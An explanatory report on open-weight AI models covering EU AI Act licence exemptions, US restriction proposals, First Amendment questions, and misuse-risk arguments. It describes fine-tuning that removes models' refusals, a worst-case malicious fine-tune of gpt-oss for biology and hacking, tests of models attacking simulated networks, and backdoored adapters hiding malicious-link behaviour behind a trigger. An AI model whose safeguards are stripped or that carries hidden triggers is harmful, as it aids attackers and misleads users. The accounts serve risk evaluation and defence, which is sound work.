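A small number of developers could change these proportions quickly. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, receive nearly half of all downloads. If the developers of even 20 of those models published their training code and a full account of their data, far more people would use open source AI than if thousands of hobbyists did the same.

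## What laws mean by open

Disputes over the word "open" matter more when a law attaches consequences to it. In the European Union, a free and open-source licence can exempt a developer from part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In the United States, officials and lawyers have discussed restricting models because anyone can download them. Neither legal system uses "open" quite as the FSF or OSI does.

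### The duties that the EU exemption lifts

The AI Act imposes duties on a general-purpose model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Uploading a free model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video.

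Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model has "systemic risk", a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
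| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Under the conditions on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model's licence must allow "the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider does not have to publish the training code or data.

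EU lawmakers knew the free software definition when they drafted the AI Act. Recital 102, in the Act's preamble (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 102*), describes a licence that lets users "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" a model, which is the GNU Project's summary of software freedom. But the list in Article 53 leaves out studying, the part of freedom 1 that is hardest to exercise with weights.

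The preamble also treats a model as highly transparent once its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This is generous, because the documentation that regulators would otherwise receive covers the training process, computing resources and energy use, which nobody can work out from the weights. The exemption therefore most benefits developers who publish only the weights. Ai2 already publishes most of this information for Olmo, so it gains little beyond not having to appoint a representative in the EU.

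*Recital 104* of the EU AI Act says that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Providers of open-source models must therefore still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy that respects authors who have reserved their rights.

The training-data summary is much less demanding than OSI's data information requirement. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main sources and, for scraped websites, the largest 10% of domains by volume of content. A food writer might learn that a big recipe site was in the data but not whether her own blog was. A skilled person could not rebuild the model from the summary, but outsiders would still learn more from it than from what many open-weight developers now disclose.

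### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model can replace some of its documentation. That reasoning doesn't extend to the extra duties on models with systemic risk, because publishing the weights is no substitute for testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting an accident. Lawmakers also restored the documentation duties for these models, which makes sense if regulators need to know how a developer trained and tested a model to judge its risks.

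The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*,

where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, a little under two thirds of the threshold. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would rule out the exemption even if Meta changed its licence.

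Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of a distilled model need not count the calculations that trained the larger model. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, would reach the threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, if every parameter is used for every token. A capable distilled model could therefore stay below the threshold, though the Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk.

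People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Turning the Olmo 3 base model into its Instruct version took about 0.6% as many GPU-hours as training the base, so a law firm that did a similar amount of fine-tuning would be far below the limit. A publisher that retrained Olmo without its books and released the result would have whatever duties apply to a new model.

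### Which licence terms disqualify a model

The Act doesn't explain how much a licence may restrict users. The Commission filled this gap on 18 July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence fails if it lacks any of the rights to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms are:

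- limits to research or noncommercial use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that begin once a user's product reaches a certain scale;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Llama 4 does not meet the Commission's criteria because its licence has a threshold of 700 million users, and Muse Spark Open does not because its licence has a revenue threshold. The Commission does allow licences to require attribution or include copyleft terms. This makes Kimi K2's licence harder to classify, because its threshold triggers only a duty to display the model's name.

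The guidelines are less consistent on safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission says a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and comparable terms for later copies. A few paragraphs later, it lets developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not discriminate unfairly.

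The later passage deals with the question directly, so developers can probably rely on it for a narrow ban. A long list of bans is riskier. BigScience could defend its ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime, since such predictions threaten fundamental rights. It would struggle to show that an unlabelled paragraph of generated text endangers the public, or that a total ban on interpreting medical results is proportionate when the user is a licensed doctor. The Commission does not say whether one excessive clause disqualifies an otherwise acceptable licence.

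The provider also can't charge for the model. The preamble excludes components offered for a price or "otherwise monetised", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103*. The Commission considers a model monetised if the provider offers it free to academics but charges businesses, makes people watch advertisements on the only site that hosts it, or collects users' personal data for anything other than security. Optional paid support does not count.

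The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4 and BLOOM, have until August 2027 to comply.

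### A licence that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a university trains a small language model entirely on freely licensed text. It publishes the data, code and weights under the Apache licence, but adds a clause to the terms for the weights that forbids using the model to design biological weapons. The university would probably qualify for the EU exemption, because the clause is narrow and addresses a serious danger to the public. The FSF would call the model nonfree, and OSI would not call it open source, because both require permission to use it for any purpose.

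Now suppose the university deletes that sentence and sells copies of the whole release for €50 each. The FSF would have no objection, because free software can be sold, and OSI's AI definition sets no price limit either. But the EU exemption, though looser than these community definitions on use, is stricter on price. The university would lose it by charging for access.

| Release | EU exemption | FSF's preliminary criteria | OSAID |
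|---|---|---|---|
| Free data, code and weights; ban on designing biological weapons | Probably yes | Nonfree | Fails |
| The same release without the ban, sold for €50 | No | Free | Probably passes |
| The same release without the ban, free of charge | Yes | Free | Passes |
| The free release again, but trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | No | Free | Passes |
| Weights under the MIT licence; code and data withheld | Yes, without systemic risk | Nonfree | Fails |

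The fifth row describes a large share of popular open-weight models, and it is where the EU's use of the term differs most from the community's. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical way to replicate a model. It also warns that the definition lets companies advertise restricted models such as Llama as open. The guidelines have largely addressed the complaint about Llama's licence, but not the one about data.

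A company that qualifies for the EU's exemption can truthfully say that EU law treats its licence as free and open-source, and few customers will know that the law leaves out the training data. A defender of the EU's approach could reply that lawmakers were deciding who should file documents, not who deserves the name "open source", but that reply would be more convincing if the exemption had another name.

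### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 but did not change the exemption for general-purpose models. The European Commission labels amended passages in its consolidated text, and there are no such labels in Article 53, which contains the exemption. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide that records 11 changes, also finds that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

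The amendments indirectly affected a separate exclusion for AI systems, which are finished applications rather than the models inside them. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibited practices, or have to meet transparency rules such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

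Lawmakers left that sentence alone but changed the rules it refers to. They added two prohibitions, on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the developer of a free "nudification" app can't avoid the Act by releasing the app under an open-source licence. Lawmakers also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For instance, a developer of free software for screening job applicants has until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026.

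### What American proposals would restrict

American proposals generally define the models they cover by whether people can get the weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked officials to study powerful models whose weights were "widely available", for instance because someone had posted them online. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but similar definitions remain in use. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, defines open-weight models as those with publicly available weights that users can run directly. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) uses almost the same definition, adding that people can modify the model.

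These definitions do not depend on training data. Olmo 3 and a DeepSeek model released without its data would qualify equally, even though Ai2 published far more with Olmo 3.

Licence terms rarely matter either, because developers can't reliably enforce them, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Meta's licence forbids military use, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used Llama anyway. A government worried about misuse will therefore care more about who can obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids. Weights can also become widely available without a public licence. Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, but somebody soon posted its weights on a file-sharing network.

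Licences play a larger role in export law. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it abandoned the rule in May 2025 before companies had to comply. The rule exempted published weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox* describes this exemption as a widely noticed loophole. US export regulations define published technology as technology available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A lawyer could therefore argue that a developer had not published a model if its licence let anyone download it but denied them freedom 2, the freedom to share copies.

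Some proposals in 2026 concerned the developer's nationality instead. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a highly capable open-weight model, on 16 July. By the end of the month, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) had described talk of banning Chinese models in the US and a public quarrel among American companies. Such a ban would cover DeepSeek's weights but not Meta's, even though DeepSeek's licence gives users more freedom.

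The government's current system is harder to assess. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, considers this arrangement licensing in practice. He also notes that the administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or how it treated open weights.

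### What a ban would involve

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends mainly on whom the ban targets.

The developer is the simplest target for regulation. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay that recommends regulating whoever controls each decision, points out that blocking an open-weight release means stopping the developer from publishing the weights, which it considers a strong step that governments should rarely take. American officials could enforce such a ban against Meta or Ai2, but they have much less power over a company in Hangzhou.

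To keep foreign models out, the government would have to target the companies that distribute or run them. Hugging Face has offices in New York and could remove a model on request. Cloud companies could refuse to host it. But people could still download the weights from a foreign site or copy them from a colleague's hard drive, and the government would find it hard to detect someone running a model offline. A ban could keep a Chinese model out of most large businesses, but hobbyists could still run it on their own computers.

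The timing of government restrictions matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Such an order could not have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since a government can stop hardware shipments more easily than file transfers.

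Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also consider how a US ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. A European hospital that had already downloaded an American model could keep using it after the ban. But it would receive no new versions, and without the training data and code it could not train a replacement by the same method. Fully open releases would leave other countries less exposed to US decisions.

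### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American ban or licensing scheme for publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If weights are speech, requiring permission to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts view with particular suspicion.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before posting the source code of an encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was unconstitutional, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

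*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights, because they function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Whether weights count as source code and whether they count as speech are separate questions. Even if weights pass the preferred-form test for source code, the speech argument depends on whether people use them to communicate, and researchers don't explain ideas to each other by sending lists of 32 billion numbers.

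Others think the analogy with instructions misdescribes language models. An essay in Lawfare calls them models of expressive activity and argues that they deserve the strongest constitutional protection, which would require the government to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and on developers' right to editorial control. He argues that a developer makes expressive choices when selecting training data and setting a model's guardrails.

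The right to receive information only weakly supports publishing weights. If a company may still offer the same model through its website, people can get the same answers without the file. The argument is stronger for a model that nobody offers online, or for people who need to ask questions in private.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out a different weakness in the editorial control argument. If a chatbot names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI might disagree, so it is hard to treat the answer as the company's message. The essay still accepts that the First Amendment may limit some laws on weights. For example, a ban on models that criticise the president would target ideas, regardless of how the law classified the weights.

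Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. The Bernstein ruling suggests what these might include, since the panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to adequate court review. A scheme with published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal would be easier to defend, and it would treat developers more fairly even if the courts decided that weights were not speech. The federal framework is unpublished, so it lacks at least the published criteria.

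Training data would matter in court even though the proposals ignore it. Barthold treats the selection of that data as expression, and a published collection of documents is much easier to recognise as speech than a file of weights. If the government banned the publication of Olmo 3's weights, Ai2 could argue with some confidence that it still had a right to publish its training code, its papers and whatever text it could lawfully share. Anyone with those materials and about $2.26 million could train a similar model, so a weights-only ban would be least effective against the most open releases.

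## The argument that open weights increase risk

The case for restricting open weights is mainly about misuse. In its simplest form, it has four premises:

1. Developers can't recall weights once they have published them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, such as its refusals of dangerous requests.
3. Developers can't monitor how people use their copies or cut off those who misuse them.
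4. A sufficiently capable model can substantially help people who want to cause serious harm.

If all four are true of a model, publishing its weights permanently increases the risk of serious harm. The first three apply to every open-weight model, even a weak one, and few people dispute them. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which depends on how capable the model is and on what attackers could do without it.

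### What a developer gives up by publishing

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But determined people can still get a copy from someone who saved one, and the developer can't repair those copies. If researchers find a way to trick a closed chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, the company can correct the model for every customer at once. Users of an open-weight model may never install the correction, especially if they want to exploit the flaw.

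Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's researchers did so with gpt-oss and brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites a study in which ordinary fine-tuning did this, and standard tests often didn't detect it.

Supporters of open models generally accept all this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes many benefits of open weights, but also lists the inability to withdraw a model and the difficulty of monitoring it among the distinctive properties of open models. Stefano Maffulli of OSI was one of the paper's 25 authors.

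But closed models are not completely secure. Users sometimes get around their safeguards through prompting, and customers who pay to fine-tune a closed model can weaken those safeguards. Thieves could also steal the weights, and then the first three premises would apply to a closed model too. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

The third premise is also weaker for very large models. Most users of Meta's Muse Spark Open, for instance, will probably have to rent access from a company that runs it. Such a company knows which model its customers are using, so it could watch for misuse on the developer's behalf. But attackers with enough money can rent the chips and run the model themselves.

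### The marginal-risk test

Even a model that gives accurate answers about dangerous subjects may not add much risk. If it only repeats what is in an encyclopedia, a would-be poisoner could have used the encyclopedia. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including closed models. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it, and applied them to the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

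1. **Identify the threat.** Attackers, who range from lone hackers to states, use a model to search programs for flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have free tools for finding flaws. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
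4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell an attacker from a legitimate security tester.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
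6. **State the assumptions.** The assessment assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models don't greatly favour attackers.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied the same framework to two risks. It concluded that open models added little cybersecurity risk beyond that of existing tools, but substantially increased the risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts produce them of a specific person on a laptop or phone. Several incidents had already harmed people. This is the clearest documented harm from open weights, and it didn't require an especially capable model.

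Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six studies could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI applied a version of this test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model, then trained it to be as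 capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the extra training raised the scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

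The extra security training made little difference to hacking performance, because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the researchers' five simulated computer networks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI released the weights after also finding that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

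This is better evidence than a refusal rate because it measures what the model can do without its safeguards. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and most of the tests involved written answers rather than laboratory work. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, OpenAI had filtered hazardous documents out of the training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on them could make it more dangerous than their tests showed.

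The results also apply only to a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Newer open-weight models are much more capable, especially at hacking. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model released the previous December.

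GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on known flaws and weren't described as malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tested only what people could obtain by prompting the model, so its results are a lower bound on what someone could obtain after removing the safeguards.

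The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
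| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. In OpenAI's 2025 study, no model could finish an attack without hints, but that study used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

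Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models on a test of building attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never built the most serious kind of attack, which would let an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

Open models can also make attacks cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt to attack the simulated network costs about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. However, DeepSeek's model is less capable, and repeated attempts on a real network might alert its owners.

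According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. During that period, it would test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay could give defenders some time, but users could still remove the stronger safeguards after the release.

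### How far open models trail closed ones

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Several later estimates are shorter. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the same kind of lag on an index that combines many tests, and its researcher Barry tracks it for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. Dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a US government estimate.

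| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Finishing long tasks | Open models as a group | About 4.4 months |
| dig.watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
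| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and abilities, but the choice of test also matters. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, so scores on those tests may make the lag look shorter than it is.

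The lag has shrunk, at least for hacking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

A lag of a few months supports both sides to some extent. A new open-weight model rarely has abilities that no closed model already has, but people can soon get similar abilities without safeguards or monitoring. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model.

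Defenders may have little time to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would catch up between August and November. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models can reproduce such a jump. Still, the figures give reason to question the assumption in the sixth step of the marginal-risk test, because defenders keep their advantage only if they use those months well.

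### When small increases add up

The marginal-risk test compares each release with what is already available, including earlier open-weight models. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it. That is about the margin by which the altered gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's R1. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but together they have raised the best open model's score by 40 points.

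In general, if release *i* adds risk *m*ᵢ, then *n* releases add

*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ,

and this total can pass any limit even if every single increase looks acceptable. Bengio and colleagues make this objection to the test, and so do Wallace and colleagues, although they had used the test to support OpenAI's release. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists.

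An absolute limit would stop total risk from growing, but only if every developer observed it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The more careful company then prevents little harm by withholding an equivalent model. The marginal-risk test is therefore reasonable for a single developer who can't influence the others, but it is a poor way for governments to judge whether a series of releases is safe.

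Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their test. It doesn't compare the risks of a release with its benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, developers could instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers compiled a list of terms common in texts about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program to let harmless documents back in during the final stage.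 Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text.

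This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the protection is permanent. The attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so an attacker with more text and computing power might succeed. The models were also small and deliberately uncompetitive, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether someone could do harm.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with the missing facts, as it might from a search tool, the filtered models could use them. Another safeguard, added after training, helped with this problem, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with outside information.

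OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of the hazardous material from training data may achieve little. It filtered hazardous documents out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts.

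Filtering would probably be harder to use against hacking. A model can be useful without knowing how to enhance a biological virus, but much of what an attacker needs to know to break into a program is also what a programmer needs to know to fix it.

### What the argument implies for the four freedoms

The argument is about publishing weights, so their licence makes little difference. Kapoor and colleagues note that malicious users can easily ignore use restrictions. Muse Spark Open's restrictive terms therefore give a hospital hardly more protection from hackers than DeepSeek's MIT licence does.

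A licence restriction might help in one way, by giving hosting sites a reason to remove versions modified for harmful purposes. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, hosting sites can ban such versions under their own terms of service, regardless of the model's licence.

For the same reason, a developer who has already decided to publish the weights adds little risk by removing the licence restrictions. More companies may use the model if their lawyers approve the licence, but the argument is not about those companies.

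The argument conflicts more directly with the freedoms themselves. Freedom 1 lets users change a model, including its refusals, and freedom 2 lets them pass on copies that the developer can't recall. The GNU Project would presumably object if a developer tried to solve the problem with a model that blocks its users' changes, as it objects to devices that run only the manufacturer's software.

Filtering the training data doesn't raise this problem. A filtered model lacks certain knowledge, but its users are free to add whatever they want, even if doing so is difficult. Omitting the biology of dangerous viruses seems to be a choice of features, and Stallman is content to leave such choices to developers.

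Someone who believes in the four freedoms can accept that a developer should keep a very dangerous model private, since an unreleased program takes no freedom from anyone. But companies that keep their weights private usually sell access to the model through their own servers. This lets them monitor users and cut them off, as people who make the misuse argument recommend, and it also gives them the control over other people's computing that Stallman objects to.

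### Whether publishing data and training code adds risk

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards without the original training data or code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that OSI's definition requires, but withholding this information evidently doesn't protect a model's safeguards.

Publishing a model's complete training recipe could still help an attacker who wants to train a new model. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker lacked both the expertise and the computing power to do this, and the recipe supplies some of the expertise. An attacker with the budget they imagined might be able to retrain Olmo 3 32B Instruct, but would usually do better to download a stronger model for free and spend the money on fine-tuning it. By the marginal-risk test, publishing a recipe therefore adds little risk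 while stronger weights are available. It could add more if the recipe contained a new method that greatly reduced the cost of training a leading model.

The data may also be dangerous in itself. A collection of public web pages adds little risk, since people can already read them, although having them in one place makes searching easier. Unpublished laboratory results on how to make a virus spread faster would be more dangerous, and a developer would have good reason to withhold them even if it never released a model.

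Filtered models are the hardest case because their protection depends on keeping certain documents out of training. If the developer also published the documents it removed, it would give attackers ready-made material for restoring the missing knowledge. Publishing the filter carries some of the same risk, since a program that recognises hazardous documents could help someone collect them.

The FSF's preliminary criteria wouldn't require a developer to publish the removed documents, because the model never learned from them. OSI's definition is stricter here, because it requires the code that filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, models and training data. However, the collection of hazardous biology texts from which they drew their list of terms is available only to researchers who apply for access.

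Neither their experiment nor OpenAI's compared attackers who had a model's training data with attackers who had only its weights, so the size of any added risk is still a matter of judgement. That risk probably depends more on what the dataset contains than on whether the release is fully open.

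## The argument that openness reduces risk

Some people defend open weights on grounds of safety as well as freedom. In July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter against limiting open-weight models. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but suggests that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

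Their case combines four claims, and each depends on the developer publishing different things.

| Claim | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can find faults | Weights to detect many faults; often data and code to trace their causes |
| Defenders gain as much as attackers | Weights |
| Users no longer depend on one supplier | Weights to keep using a model; data and code to train its successor |
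| More people share power over AI | Weights to adapt models and sell services; data and code to develop new ones |

Mozilla, which signed the letter, wrote in August that the details of what developers share determine whether openness delivers the safety it promises.

### Many eyes and unreadable numbers

The first claim comes from ordinary software. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program, somebody will understand any fault in it. This was never entirely reliable. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, software that protects much of the web's traffic, was in public source code for about two years before anyone reported it. But once someone found it, programmers could identify and correct the faulty lines.

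Nobody can do that with a file of weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models can. The models examined adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. One adapter was harmless, while another contained a hidden behaviour, such as inserting malicious links. OpenAI's Astra told them apart from the numbers alone 13 times out of 32 at one setting and 17 times out of 32 when it reasoned for longer. Guessing would get 16 right on average. Astra did not identify the hidden behaviour or the keyword that triggered it in any of the 64 attempts.

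With open weights, outsiders can learn a lot by running a model and measuring what happens inside it. The simplest tests only involve questioning the model, which outsiders can also do without the weights. But the provider of a closed model can close a tester's account, and doesn't normally let outsiders see the model's internal calculations.

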